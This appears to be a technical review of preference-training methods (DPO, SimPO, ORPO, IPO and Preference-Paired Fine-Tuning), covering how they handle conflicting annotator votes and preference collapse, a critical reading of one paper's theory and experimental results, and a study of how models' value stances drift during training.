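For two single-token answers, both objectives can be solved by hand. With γ = 0, SimPO gives the same odds as DPO from an even reference, (7/3)^(1/β). A positive γ exaggerates the majority further. At β = 1 and γ = 1, for example, the model gives cautious answers 80.7% of the time. SimPO resembles DPO here because, with fixed-length answers, it belongs to the same family of objectives (*Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, 2024). But on a 50/50 vote, DPO keeps the reference model's odds, while SimPO pulls the model to an even split.

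ORPO's comparison term is smallest at 60.4% caution, because with two complementary answers the log of the odds ratio is twice the log-odds of caution. Its SFT term is smallest at 70%, so the combined loss is smallest between the two and doesn't push caution above 70%. This probably depends on there being only two possible answers, but it shows that including a rejected answer in the data doesn't necessarily exaggerate the majority.

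### The signal against a rejected answer

A rejected answer provides information that SFT lacks. The model in the previous section gave the cautious answer 50% probability, a sensible bold answer 30%, and a reckless one 20%. An SFT step on the cautious answer shifted the odds between the other two slightly towards the reckless one. Suppose instead that an annotator prefers the cautious answer to the reckless one, and that each answer has its own logit. The DPO gradient raises the cautious answer's logit, lowers the reckless answer's by the same amount, and leaves the sensible bold answer's unchanged. If the two logits each move by 0.5, the probabilities become 66% for the cautious answer, 24% for the sensible bold one, and 10% for the reckless one. The sensible bold answer goes from 1.5 times as likely as the reckless one to about 2.5 times.

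However, the same gradient pushes down the probability of the sensible bold answer whenever it loses a comparison. DPO can distinguish a minority view from a bad answer only by how often each loses. Suppose the sensible answer loses to the cautious one 70% of the time and the reckless answer loses to it 99% of the time. At β = 1, with a reference model that gives the answers equal probability, the model in a two-way choice with the cautious answer would give the sensible answer 30% and the reckless answer 1%. At β = 0.1, both probabilities would be close to zero.

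*When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on image generators, treats minority labels as harmful to DPO and introduces a variant that finds and suppresses them. The method estimates which labels are in the minority from the model's own predictions, because asking people to relabel a large dataset would cost too much. Suppressing minority labels makes sense when they are mistakes, such as a click on the wrong picture, but for the start-up question it would remove the considered opinion of 30 people.

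### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. The paper studies reinforcement learning with a reward model, but its argument also applies to DPO, which has the same optimum in theory. A better reward model doesn't solve the problem, because the bias remains even when the rewards describe human preferences perfectly.

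Xiao and colleagues describe two routes to collapse. The first is a small β. In their example, β = 0.1 and any preference above 70% produces a probability above 99%, in line with the table. They also use 0.1 as one of three values in their experiments, so the example isn't an artificial extreme. The second route is a lopsided reference model, which causes trouble even at β = 1. If the reference model gives cautious answers 99% of the time, a 70% vote for caution raises this to 99.6%, although the voters wanted less caution than the model already showed.

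To find out whether real reference models are lopsided, they sampled two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and compared the answers' probabilities. In most pairs, one answer was vastly more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. They suspect that length is part of the reason. That seems likely, and it weakens the evidence for a collapse of values. Even if every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer with 50 extra tokens is about 190 times less likely, whatever it recommends. A model can give one text a much higher probability than another and still produce cautious and bold advice equally often, because the probability of each kind of advice is the sum over many texts.

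Their remedy is to replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which rewards spreading probability over many answers. In the two-answer case, the optimal log-odds are then exactly *m*, so a 70% vote gives 70% cautious answers regardless of the reference model. The simple version failed badly on text because most possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and without a reference model nothing kept OPT-1.3B from producing them. Its perplexity rose to over 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard training. A second version applies the entropy bonus only to answers that the reference model gives a reasonably high probability. It reduced the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B.

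Whether collapse is harmful depends on how the model is used. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain that asks a model whether customers would prefer a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish, and the chain needs to know what proportion would prefer each. For individuals who reveal nothing about themselves, the majority's advice is more likely to suit them, as in the start-up example. Even then, collapse removes information about the other 30%, which a developer would need to notice that the question has two good answers.

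### Hidden context and the counting of votes

With more than two answers, preference training no longer follows a simple majority. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that when hidden context influences the annotators, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data and comparisons between uniformly chosen pairs.

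Suppose the start-up question has a third answer, going part-time. Fifty-five percent of annotators rank the answers stay, part-time, leave, and the other 45% rank them part-time, leave, stay. A majority prefers staying to going part-time. But staying wins only 55% of its comparisons on average, while going part-time wins 72.5%, because everybody prefers it to leaving. The reward model therefore ranks part-time first. Without the answer "leave", staying would have come first.

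IPO uses this count directly. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes IPO's reward as the probability that an answer beats one drawn from the reference model, which is a Borda count weighted by how often each rival appears. The choice of which answers annotators see therefore also influences the result. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives an explicit formula for the IPO optimum in which the sampling strategy and the reference model appear separately. With only two answers, sampling makes no difference, so the table omits it.

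Borda count also ignores how much people care. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Suppose that 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about it and 20% gain twenty units. Mentioning the grant then adds an average of 3.2 units per user, even though users would vote against it four to one.

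The paper proves that the votes do give the right order when hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer. It also proves that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, however many there are. Utilities that count intensity aren't automatically better, though. The paper acknowledges that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

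A related limit concerns who cast which vote. A 70/30 result could mean that 70% of people firmly want caution and 30% firmly want boldness. Or everybody could be undecided and choose caution with a probability of 70%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, for a class of estimators that includes most practical learning methods, anonymous comparisons can't reliably reveal how much preferences vary between people. Two judgements by the same person are enough to overcome this. If we asked each annotator twice, the firm ones would always repeat their answer, and the undecided ones would agree with themselves only 58% of the time. (The paper calls such data "paired preferences", where the pair consists of two judgements by one person.)

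*Distributional Preference Learning* shows how hidden context can affect a real reward model. It uses a public dataset in which annotators judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. It tests whether reward models prefer an unsafe answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful output. The model trained only on helpfulness preferred the unsafe answer 52.4% of the time. The model trained only on harmlessness did so 3.7% of the time, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained on both preferred the unsafe answer 25.1% of the time.

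Their alternative is a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. A wide distribution suggests that the annotators applied different standards. In the better of two versions, judging answers by the low end of the distribution reduced the preference for unsafe answers to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. These tests covered reward models, not finished chatbots, but they suggest that a distribution can reveal some contradictions that a single score per answer would hide.

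### Which models are optimal under SFT and DPO?

The calculations so far cover only answers that were compared. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, examine what happens to all the other answers. Their Theorem 1 describes the models that minimize each loss, assuming both losses reach zero. Under SFT, such a model must give the chosen answer a probability of 1, while under DPO it must give the rejected answer a probability of 0 but can give the chosen answer any probability above 0.

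The proof uses three possible answers, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. A model with probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has zero DPO loss, even though the chosen answer has become less likely and the third answer, which nobody judged, has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. SFT on the chosen answer reaches its minimum loss only when the probabilities are 1, 0 and 0.

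Contradictory votes make zero loss impossible, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to the start-up data, but a similar difference between SFT and DPO remains. Suppose the reference model is the same, the first answer is cautious, the second is bold, and the cautious answer wins 70% of the votes. SFT on chosen responses then has one optimum, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. DPO at β = 1 requires only that the cautious answer be 3.5 times as likely as the bold one, because it multiplies the reference odds of 1.5 by 7/3. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 satisfy this, and so do 0.07, 0.02 and 0.91.

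The theorem describes which models the loss allows, not which one training will produce. If each answer has its own logit, DPO never changes the third answer's logit. Training on the 70/30 vote would then end at probabilities of about 0.42, 0.12 and 0.46, and training on the single unanimous comparison would drive the chosen answer's probability towards 1. So the strange solution with 0.8 on the third answer can arise only because answers in a real network share parameters. Researchers have observed chosen answers becoming less likely during DPO, so the problem isn't merely hypothetical.

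Yin and colleagues consider this freedom an advantage when the best answer may be missing from the data, as with the fastest possible version of a program. It seems less reassuring for questions of value, because nobody has approved the career advice in the third answer, whereas a program's speed can be measured afterwards.

### Preference-Paired Fine-Tuning

Preference descriptors resolve the contradiction for DPO just as they do for SFT. If the prompt includes "I prefer to avoid risk", annotators who follow it will all choose the cautious answer. Preference-Paired Fine-Tuning (PFT), the method of Wang and colleagues, uses the descriptors but has no rejected answers. For a scenario *x*, it takes a descriptor *p*₊ with its answer *y*₊ and the opposite descriptor *p*₋ with its answer *y*₋, and minimizes

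λ₊ ℓ(*x*, *p*₊, *y*₊) + λ₋ ℓ(*x*, *p*₋, *y*₋)

averaged over all conflict pairs. Here ℓ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of SFT, and the two λs are weights. Nothing in the formula compares one answer with the other.

With both weights equal to 1, the gradient for a conflict pair is *g*₊ + *g*₋, the sum of the gradients for its two examples. Conditional SFT on the pooled data treats each pair as two separate examples, so its expected gradient is the average, (*g*₊ + *g*₋)/2. The factor of 2 can be offset by changing the learning rate, and it doesn't affect where the loss reaches its minimum. The only remaining difference is how the examples are batched. PFT always puts both halves of a pair into the same update, while in shuffled SFT the balance between the two kinds of example varies randomly from batch to batch.

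This difference is probably small at the batch sizes Wang and colleagues list, which come to 16 examples per update on one GPU. In a shuffled run, about 79% of updates would contain between 6 and 10 examples from each side. In the earlier model, the logit is *a* + *bd*, with *d* = +1 or −1 for the descriptor. At the start of training, the average gradient for *b* is −0.5 in every batch. The gradient for *a* is exactly zero in a balanced batch, and in a shuffled one it varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.125. Pairing removes some noise, but this noise would mostly average out over many updates anyway.

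Wang and colleagues nonetheless report that PFT scored higher than SFT on both sides of a conflict in most of their comparisons. Either the batching matters more than it does in this simple model, or the two runs differed in some other way.

### The second-order term

Their own argument for updating on both sides at once rests on the order-dependent term that appears when training alternates between the sides. If the cautious example goes first, the bold gradient applies to parameters that the first step has already changed, and the two steps together equal one joint step plus

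η² λ₊ λ₋ *H*₋ *g*₊

where η is the learning rate and *H*₋ is the Hessian of the bold example's loss, which measures how quickly its gradient changes as the parameters move. In the reverse order, the term contains *H*₊ *g*₋ instead.

In the one-logit model, the term gives a tiny advantage to the side that trains last. As a fraction of a single step, this advantage is η times the curvature, or 2.5% at the earlier step size of 0.1. At Wang and colleagues' learning rate of 0.00005, it is about 0.001%. Real networks can have much higher curvature, and common optimizers rescale their steps, so this figure is only illustrative.

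With a descriptor, the term *H*₋ *g*₊ can be exactly zero. In the model with *a* and *b*, a step on the cautious example raises both parameters by the same amount. The bold example has *d* = −1, so its logit is *a* − *b* and the two changes cancel, leaving the bold gradient unchanged. Interference between the sides therefore depends on how similarly the network processes prompts with the two descriptors.

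The argument also compares PFT with strict alternation between single examples, which isn't what pooled SFT normally does. Like PFT, pooled SFT with shuffled batches sums gradients from both sides before each update, so order effects occur only between batches. PFT has these effects too, because its successive batches contain different scenarios. The second-order term is a reason to prefer PFT to alternating single examples, but it gives little reason to prefer PFT to well-mixed conditional SFT.

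### The two propositions about PFT

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation of why PFT should generalize to preferences that the training data doesn't include. They represent each preference as a point in a space and assume that one user's preferences lie on a smooth surface within it. The trained descriptors are anchor points on that surface. Proposition 1 says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss for any preference on the surface is at most

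(the highest average training loss at any anchor) + *L*ε + √(ln(2*M*/δ)/(2*n*))

Here ε is the greatest distance from any point on the surface to its nearest anchor, and *L* is the sensitivity, a limit on how fast the loss can change as the descriptor changes. The last term accounts for sampling error with *n* examples for each of *M* anchors. With two anchors, 1,000 examples each and δ = 0.05, this term is about 0.05.

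According to Proposition 2, PFT makes this bound strictly tighter than training on a single preference does, for two reasons. The first is coverage. With anchors at both ends of the line from risk-averse to risk-taking, no point is further than half the line's length from an anchor. That is true, but it follows from having both preferences in the data, so conditional SFT on the pooled examples has the same anchors and the same ε.

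The second reason is that training on opposite preferences together supposedly lowers the sensitivity *L*. The proposition includes this claim without a derivation. The appendix says PFT lowers *L* "empirically", but the paper reports no measurement of *L*.

The proof of Proposition 1 assumes that the loss always lies between 0 and 1, but cross-entropy has no upper limit. When the answer is a single token, such as the letter of an option, the loss exceeds 1 if the model assigns the correct option a probability below about 37%. The proof also assumes that the model is fixed before the examples are drawn, but the training loss is measured on examples the model has already learned from. Using a separate set of test examples would avoid this second problem.

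The proof relies on another assumption, stated in a footnote. One step moves from a new preference to the nearest anchor, and it requires the data to stay roughly the same. Wang and colleagues reply that their scenarios are the same for both preferences, which reduces the difference. But the correct answers are opposite, which is the difference that matters in a value conflict.

Finally, low sensitivity is a questionable goal here, because the bound can be lower for a model that ignores its descriptors than for one that follows them. Suppose a model follows its descriptors well and gives the cautious option a probability of 90% after "I prefer to avoid risk" and 10% after "I enjoy taking risks". The loss on the cautious answer is 0.105 in the first case and 2.303 in the second. If the descriptors are a distance *D* apart, *L* must be at least 2.197/*D*, and the midpoint is *D*/2 from either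 anchor. *L*ε is then at least 1.10, and the whole bound exceeds 1.2. A model that ignored the descriptors and picked an option by coin flip would have a sensitivity of zero and a loss of 0.693, so its bound would also be 0.693.

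## An experiment on opposite preferences in one model

Wang and colleagues tested PFT on three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They made six comparisons of its multiple-choice accuracy with that of SFT on examples from both sides. PFT was more accurate in five, once by almost 18 points, and tied in the sixth. This is surprising because the two methods minimize almost the same loss.

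### The dilemmas and how to score them

Half of these comparisons use the Value Conflict Dilemma dataset (VCD), which contains 4,652 dilemmas from everyday and professional life. GPT-4o wrote the dilemmas and labelled the options. Each dilemma falls on one of four axes: risk-taking or risk-averse, competitive or collaborative, immediate or delayed gratification, and intuitive or analytical decision-making. The instructions to GPT-4o required that all options be reasonable and that the question never mention the preference, so only the descriptor indicates which side a model should take.

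Annotators checked 200 of the dilemmas and agreed with each other 97.23% of the time. They also found that nearly every option fitted only one side of its axis, which matters for the scoring.

Suppose the start-up question is a typical dilemma with four options: resign this week, join and invest some savings, stay in the job, or wait until the start-up has a year of funding. Resigning and investing have the label "risk-taking", while staying and waiting have the label "risk-averse". Wang and colleagues score such a question in two ways. In pick-one scoring, the model names a single option, so after the descriptor "I enjoy taking risks", either resigning or investing counts as correct. In select-all scoring, the model lists every option that fits the descriptor. With the same descriptor, listing both resigning and investing scores 1, listing only one scores 0.5, and any list that includes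 staying or waiting scores 0.

Select-all is much harder than pick-one. A model guessing at random would average 50% on pick-one but only 12.5% on select-all, where it would have an equal chance of selecting or leaving out each of the four options.

Models also answer open-ended questions, and GPT-4o-mini rates how strongly each answer shows the requested preference, from 0 to 10. Human annotators judged 83% of a sample of these ratings reasonable, but noticed that fluent answers tended to get slightly higher ratings even when they didn't fully match the preference.

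The other three comparisons use the Behavioral Question Datasets (BQD), which cover hallucination, short-sightedness and sycophancy. Wang and colleagues took these from an existing collection of seven behaviours and dropped the rest because they had too little training data or little to do with individual preferences. The two sides are less evenly matched here than caution and boldness are. One descriptor is "hallucinate a lot", and its opposite asks for accuracy. A high score on the first side means that the model picks false statements when told to. This tests control, but it is hardly a conflict between two defensible values.

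### Training and baselines

Wang and colleagues trained on about 1,000 examples per run. They used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. With 16 examples per update and three passes through the data, an SFT run has about 190 updates. According to the appendix, PFT shares these settings. DPO used the same learning rate but made ten passes instead of three.

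For each method, they trained a separate model on each side of the conflicts and another on both sides together. With DPO, training on both sides means the bold answer is chosen after "I enjoy taking risks" and rejected after "I prefer to avoid risk". Two more baselines were CPO (controllable preference optimization), a preference method designed for several objectives at once, and CAA (contrastive activation addition), which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations as it generates text, without changing its weights.

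All three models are "Instruct" versions, so their developers had already given them alignment training. The "untrained" scores below were measured before Wang and colleagues trained the models further.

### Single-value SFT did what it was trained to do

Before training, Qwen2.5-3B scored 48.30% on one side of the dilemmas and 63.51% on the other. SFT on the first side alone raised its score there to 85.29% and lowered its score on the second side to 35.32%. The drop doesn't show that SFT failed on the second side, because the model wasn't trained on it.

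The scores also measure how much the descriptor changed the model's choices. Suppose the model picks a bold option with probability *a* after the risk-taking descriptor and *b* after the risk-averse one. Since every option has exactly one label, the model's two pick-one scores are *a* and 1 − *b*. Their sum minus 1 is *a* − *b*, the difference the descriptor makes. If the model ignores descriptors, *a* equals *b* and the scores always average 50%, however strongly the model favors one side.

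By this measure, the descriptor shifted the untrained model's choices by 12 percentage points and the trained model's by 21. So single-value SFT didn't make this model less responsive to the descriptor. What changed was its general tendency. Averaged over both descriptors, it picked options from the trained side 42% of the time before training and 75% afterwards. (This assumes that every answer named a valid option. Invalid answers would count as wrong on both sides.)

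On the behavioural questions, single-value SFT made Llama-3.1-8B less responsive. After SFT on the side that includes hallucination, it scored 99.33% on that side and 32.00% on the other, a shift of 31 points, compared with 43 points for the untrained model.

Wang and colleagues' abstract leads with the comparison between PFT and single-value SFT, which mostly measures the benefit of having seen both sides.

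### Training on both sides

SFT on both sides is the fairer baseline. These are the average pick-one scores on the dilemmas:

| Model | Pooled SFT | PFT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 79.63% | 85.07% | 5.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.82% | 74.96% | 15.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.62% | 88.88% | 2.26 |

For Qwen2.5-3B, most of the improvement comes from including both sides in the training data. The untrained average was 55.9%, and pooled SFT added about 24 points and PFT another 5. For Llama, the methods score similarly. Only the Qwen2.5-7B result is consistent with the claim that SFT fails on opposite values, since pooled SFT left that model below its untrained score of 66.00%.

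The behavioural questions give a different pattern:

| Model | Untrained | Pooled SFT | DPO on both sides | PFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.00% | 52.00% | 63.00% | 69.67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.67% | 68.00% | 71.00% | 77.33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.33% | 96.67% | 94.00% | 96.67% |

On these questions, pooled SFT hurt the 3B model and helped the 7B model, the reverse of its effects on the dilemmas. DPO did better than pooled SFT on both Qwen models but worse on Llama. It never beat PFT, even though it trained with a rejected answer for every chosen one and made more than three times as many passes through the data. So the rejected answers don't seem to have been essential for learning to follow a descriptor, as one would expect if the descriptor removes the contradiction.

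### The weight sweep and the multi-pair test

Wang and colleagues varied the two weights in PFT's loss when training Qwen2.5-3B on the dilemmas. They raised one weight from 0 to 1, then lowered the other. The model did poorly when either weight was 0. Even a small positive weight considerably improved performance on the corresponding side, and select-all accuracy was highest when both weights were 1.

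This is consistent with the model having learned to use the descriptor, since any positive weight then leaves the target answers unchanged, though a small weight may slow learning. If the prompts had no descriptors, the weights would determine the mix of bold and cautious advice the model was trained to give. With a weight of 0.2 on the bold side and 1 on the cautious side, bold advice would be the target one time in six, and the model would almost never give it at the test temperature of 0.1.

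In a further test, training on a single axis with 1,000 examples gave the highest accuracy on that axis but didn't carry over well to the other three. A model trained on all four axes at once ("Multi (1k)") had about the same average accuracy and was more balanced, and "Multi (4k)" did better still.

The caption defines these labels as the number of examples per axis, but that can't be right for the larger run. It would need 16,000 examples, and the dataset has only 4,652 dilemmas, or 9,304 examples if each is answered from both sides. The labels are more likely totals. If so, "Multi (1k)" matched the average of the single-axis models with about 250 examples per axis, which is more impressive than matching it with 1,000.

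The poor transfer between axes also limits the usefulness of PFT's theoretical bound. The bound guarantees good results only for preferences near those in the training data, and "I like to compete" evidently isn't very near for a model trained to follow "I enjoy taking risks".

Wang and colleagues also used the multiple-choice test MMLU to check whether training damaged the models' general knowledge. The Qwen models' scores barely changed. Llama's fell from 68.0% to about 66.7%, so training may have damaged its knowledge slightly.

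### Checking the headline claims

According to the abstract, PFT reaches an accuracy of up to 96.6%. The table lists this score as 96.67%, but Llama with pooled SFT has the same average and the same score on each side (98.67% and 94.67%). PFT's best result is therefore not evidence that it improves on SFT.

On Llama, DPO trained on both sides had higher open-ended scores than PFT, with 8.93 against 8.69 for the side that includes hallucination and 8.30 against 8.29 for the opposite side. The abstract is therefore wrong to call 8.69 the highest open-ended score.

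Two of the printed averages are wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B on the behavioural questions, CAA scores 61.87% and 56.17% in one row, and 61.97% and 56.00% in the other. Both rows give the average as 69.18%, but the correct figure is 59.0%. The printed average would put CAA almost level with PFT's 69.67%, while the correct one is slightly below the untrained model's. The error doesn't affect the comparison of PFT with SFT.

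The abstract also reports a "44.76% improvement in user-specific preference alignment" from rapid customization, in which a model that has already had PFT infers a user's preferences from three items of that user's history and then uses the result as a prompt. The comparison is with single-preference models, not with pooled SFT. It isn't clear where the number comes from, or whether it means percentage points or a relative gain. The section on customization gives no accuracy figures and only refers to a chart of results by preference type. In the table for the behavioural questions, no PFT average exceeds a single-preference average for the same model by 44.76 points or by 44.76%.

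The claim seems to be a late addition. An earlier version of the paper, *Personalization Under Value Conflict*, which Wang, Lin and colleagues submitted to ICLR 2026 and later withdrew, had no such number in its abstract. There they claimed that PFT needs about 40% less data than single-preference fine-tuning. In the later version, PFT's accuracy drops to that of single-preference models at around 650 examples, which would mean 35% less data. But the baseline is again a model trained on only one side. If an "example" in PFT means a conflict pair, 650 examples contain 1,300 answers, so PFT may not need less data.

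### Why would PFT beat pooled SFT?

PFT and SFT on the same conflict pairs differ only in how they batch the examples, provided that both use descriptors. Pooled SFT almost certainly did use them, which makes it conditional SFT. After pooled SFT, the descriptor shifted Llama's choices on the behavioural questions by 93 points, compared with 43 before training, and a model could hardly learn that from prompts that looked identical for both sides. The baseline's high scores on Llama are therefore what the theory predicts.

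SFT and PFT may have trained on different amounts of data. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 examples for each, but if a PFT example is a conflict pair, PFT trained on twice as many answers, and each update used 32 answers instead of 16. At such a small scale, this could easily add a few points, although they report that more data didn't noticeably improve the results.

The PFT and SFT training data may also differ in whether they explain the answers. The PFT data included step-by-step explanations written by a larger model, but it isn't clear that the SFT data did. To address the worry that PFT merely copies these explanations, Wang and colleagues generated them with ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek in turn. They found almost no difference in the results and concluded that the gains come from PFT itself. But this only shows that it doesn't matter which strong model writes the explanations. Testing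 whether the explanations themselves matter would require removing them from PFT or adding the same ones to SFT.

The SFT runs also show signs of a problem unrelated to contradictory values. The clearest case is single-value SFT with Qwen2.5-3B on the behavioural questions. Training on the side that includes hallucination lowered accuracy on that side from 64.00% to 46.00%, and training on the opposite side lowered accuracy there from 56.00% to 48.67%, although neither dataset contained both sides. The first model averaged 38.67%, well below the 50% that a model would get by ignoring the descriptor, so it must have either given invalid answers fairly often or picked options that went against the descriptor.

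The same model's open-ended score on the trained side rose slightly, from 5.12 to 5.53, the highest of any Qwen2.5-3B model in the table. Pooled SFT also had a lower pick-one average than the untrained model but slightly higher open-ended scores on both sides. This looks more like trouble with the multiple-choice format than a failure to learn the preferences. If so, PFT's 18-point lead over pooled SFT on the pick-one questions is weak evidence about value conflicts.

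Qwen2.5-7B on the dilemmas is the other case in which pooled SFT did worse than no training, and its pick-one scores also look odd. After PFT, the 7B model had lower pick-one accuracy than the 3B model (74.96% against 85.07%). But it did better than the 3B model in the comparison of explanation writers, which used select-all scoring (53% to 55% against 44% or 45%). Select-all is the harder test, so it would be strange for the 7B model to do better on it if it had learned the preferences less well.

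### How much could be chance?

Every pick-one score for SFT, DPO and PFT on the behavioural questions is a multiple of 1/150, so there were probably 150 test questions per side. Across both sides, the standard error of the difference between two methods would then be a little under 4 points. PFT's leads of 17.67 and 9.33 points on the Qwen models are too large to result from the choice of test questions alone.

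However, two training runs with identical data and settings can also produce different models, because the initial LoRA matrices and the order of the examples are random. The appendix on experimental settings mentions neither repeated runs nor random seeds. The effect of this randomness varies a lot between studies. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated LoRA fine-tuning with different seeds and found that the variation between runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar, which reflects only the choice of test questions. If that ratio held here, the combined standard error would be 8 or 9 points, and the 9.33-point lead could easily be due to chance.

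*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that the random seed had similarly large effects on some language-understanding tasks. On one task, accuracy across five seeds had a variance of 18.22, or a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The difference in accuracy between two such runs would have a standard deviation of 6 points, which is more than PFT's lead on the dilemmas with Qwen2.5-3B or Llama.

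On the other hand, *AQLoRA* (2026) reports a standard deviation of less than 0.2 points over three seeds on Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models that Wang and colleagues used. With so little variation, even Llama's 2.26-point difference would be real. (On a smaller model, repeated runs with the same seed varied as much as runs with different seeds, so fixing the seed wouldn't have made the results reproducible.)

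The comparison of explanation writers provides some direct evidence of how stable PFT is, since it amounts to training each model three times on slightly different data. Select-all accuracy varied by only one or two points, so PFT seems fairly stable. There is no similar check on pooled SFT, which produced the suspicious scores.

PFT was ahead in five comparisons and behind in none, so chance may not explain all of its lead. But there is little reason to credit the pairing, because the lead is large where pooled SFT behaved strangely and small or absent on Llama, where pooled SFT worked well. A ceiling effect could explain the tie at 96.67%, but it less easily explains the small difference on the dilemmas. A convincing test would give SFT and PFT the same prompts, answers and explanations, change only whether both halves of a pair share an update, and repeat each run with several seeds.

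### Stated and unstated preferences

The experiment shows that one small model can learn to follow either of two opposite descriptors, and that about 1,000 examples can be enough. Llama did so almost perfectly on the behavioural questions with both pooled SFT and PFT. This is good evidence against the general claim that SFT can't handle opposite values, at least when the prompt states which one to follow.

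The training and test dilemmas come from the same distribution, though, and GPT-4o wrote both. If GPT-4o tends to describe cautious options in similar words (secure, steady, gradual), a model could score well by matching those words to the descriptor. That model might do worse on human-written dilemmas, or on options whose risks are less obvious.

Multiple-choice scores may also misjudge what a model does in conversation. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* tested models with ConflictScope, a method that generates scenarios in which two values conflict. Models favoured protective values such as harmlessness less, and personal values such as user autonomy more, in open-ended answers than in multiple-choice ones. In the same study, putting a target ranking of values in the system prompt improved models' agreement with that ranking by 14%. Some control over stated values is therefore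 possible without fine-tuning, and the untrained Llama's 71.33% on the behavioural questions also suggests this.

These accuracy scores provide very little evidence of how the model behaves when a user states no preference. A model could score 100% on both sides and still give everyone cautious advice when the descriptor is missing. Pick-one accuracy can't detect this because there is no correct side without a descriptor. Testing two opposite descriptors also doesn't show how the model would treat someone who is moderately cautious, or who takes risks at work but not with savings.

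The customization test comes closest to this problem, because the model has to infer the preference from a user's history. The inferred preference is still a fixed description, though, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PFT doesn't yet track preferences over the long term. Other researchers have made inference the main task. Singh, Hsu and colleagues train a model to infer a new user's reward function from a few labelled choices, so the training rewards accurate inferences about a person. *Beyond Static Profiles* (2026) introduces S2Pref, a dataset of 10,000 entries in which the preference is implicit in a dialogue and may be stable or specific to the situation. A model that has learned to follow "I prefer to avoid risk" would first have to infer that a user who mentions a new mortgage might want the cautious answer.

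## Experiments that trace a model's values through training

People rarely say which side they are on when they ask a chatbot about immigration, so the answer depends on the stance the model picked up in training. Bhatia and colleagues tried to find out when models pick up such stances. They trained four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion), first with SFT and then with a preference method. At regular intervals they saved a copy of each model and asked it the same 550 questions.

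The questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries. GPT-4o rephrased the prompts as questions and kept only those that involved a matter of values with more than one side. To check GPT-4o's classification of the models' stances, Bhatia and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify 25,000 answers. The two sets of classifications matched for 93% of the answers, so the choice of classifier probably doesn't matter much.

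Bhatia and colleagues report two numbers for each stance. The drift magnitude is the change in the stance's average probability between the start and end of a training stage. The drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. If support for immigration rose from 20% to 50% and got there a tenth of the way through, the magnitude would be 0.30 and the time 0.1.

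### SFT follows its data

Bhatia and colleagues compared two public datasets for SFT. WildChat contains about 256,000 training examples from real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains about 47,000 instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model generated. Neither is meant to teach political views. But when the researchers retrieved the examples most similar to their questions, they classified 72.3% of those from WildChat as neutral and 67% of those from Alpaca as supportive.

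The models picked up these leanings. On immigration, fine-tuning on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers by 0.38. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised that share by only 0.01 and raised the share of supportive answers by 0.15. Both runs used the same model and loss, so the difference must come from the data.

WildChat already contained neutral answers for the model to copy, so the model's neutrality may not have come from averaging opposite views. In a sample of 500 of these answers, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. The model mostly learned to avoid the question by training on such refusals.

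Both datasets mix stances, so training on them is effectively pooled SFT, and the results can show whether the models copied the frequencies of those stances. The smaller Llama model must have been neutral on abortion at least 86% of the time after WildChat, because DPO later lowered that share by 86 percentage points. This is higher than the 72.3% neutral share in the data, but that figure covers all topics. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 may also have slightly favored the majority stance. The result fits the theory but doesn't test it precisely.

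The change on WildChat was also fast, with a drift time of 0.09. Bhatia and colleagues saved their first copy of the model at about that point, so the change may have been even faster. Still, the model had trained on about 64,000 examples by then, more than Alpaca contains.

### Preference training on ordinary datasets

Bhatia and colleagues then used PPO, DPO and SimPO to train the SFT models on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 contrastive pairs from each. They concluded that preference optimization causes "minimal to no value drift". They add that a later analysis of Google's Gemini found a similar pattern for safety.

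Most of the changes were small, but some were not. After training on UltraFeedback, support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. Both increases are larger than the 0.15 that Alpaca added to support for immigration, which Bhatia and colleagues count as a real effect of SFT. A fairer summary is that preference training on these datasets usually moved stances less than SFT on WildChat did.

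They attribute this to a small value gap between the chosen and rejected answers. In most pairs, the two took almost the same stance and differed in style, such as tone or length.

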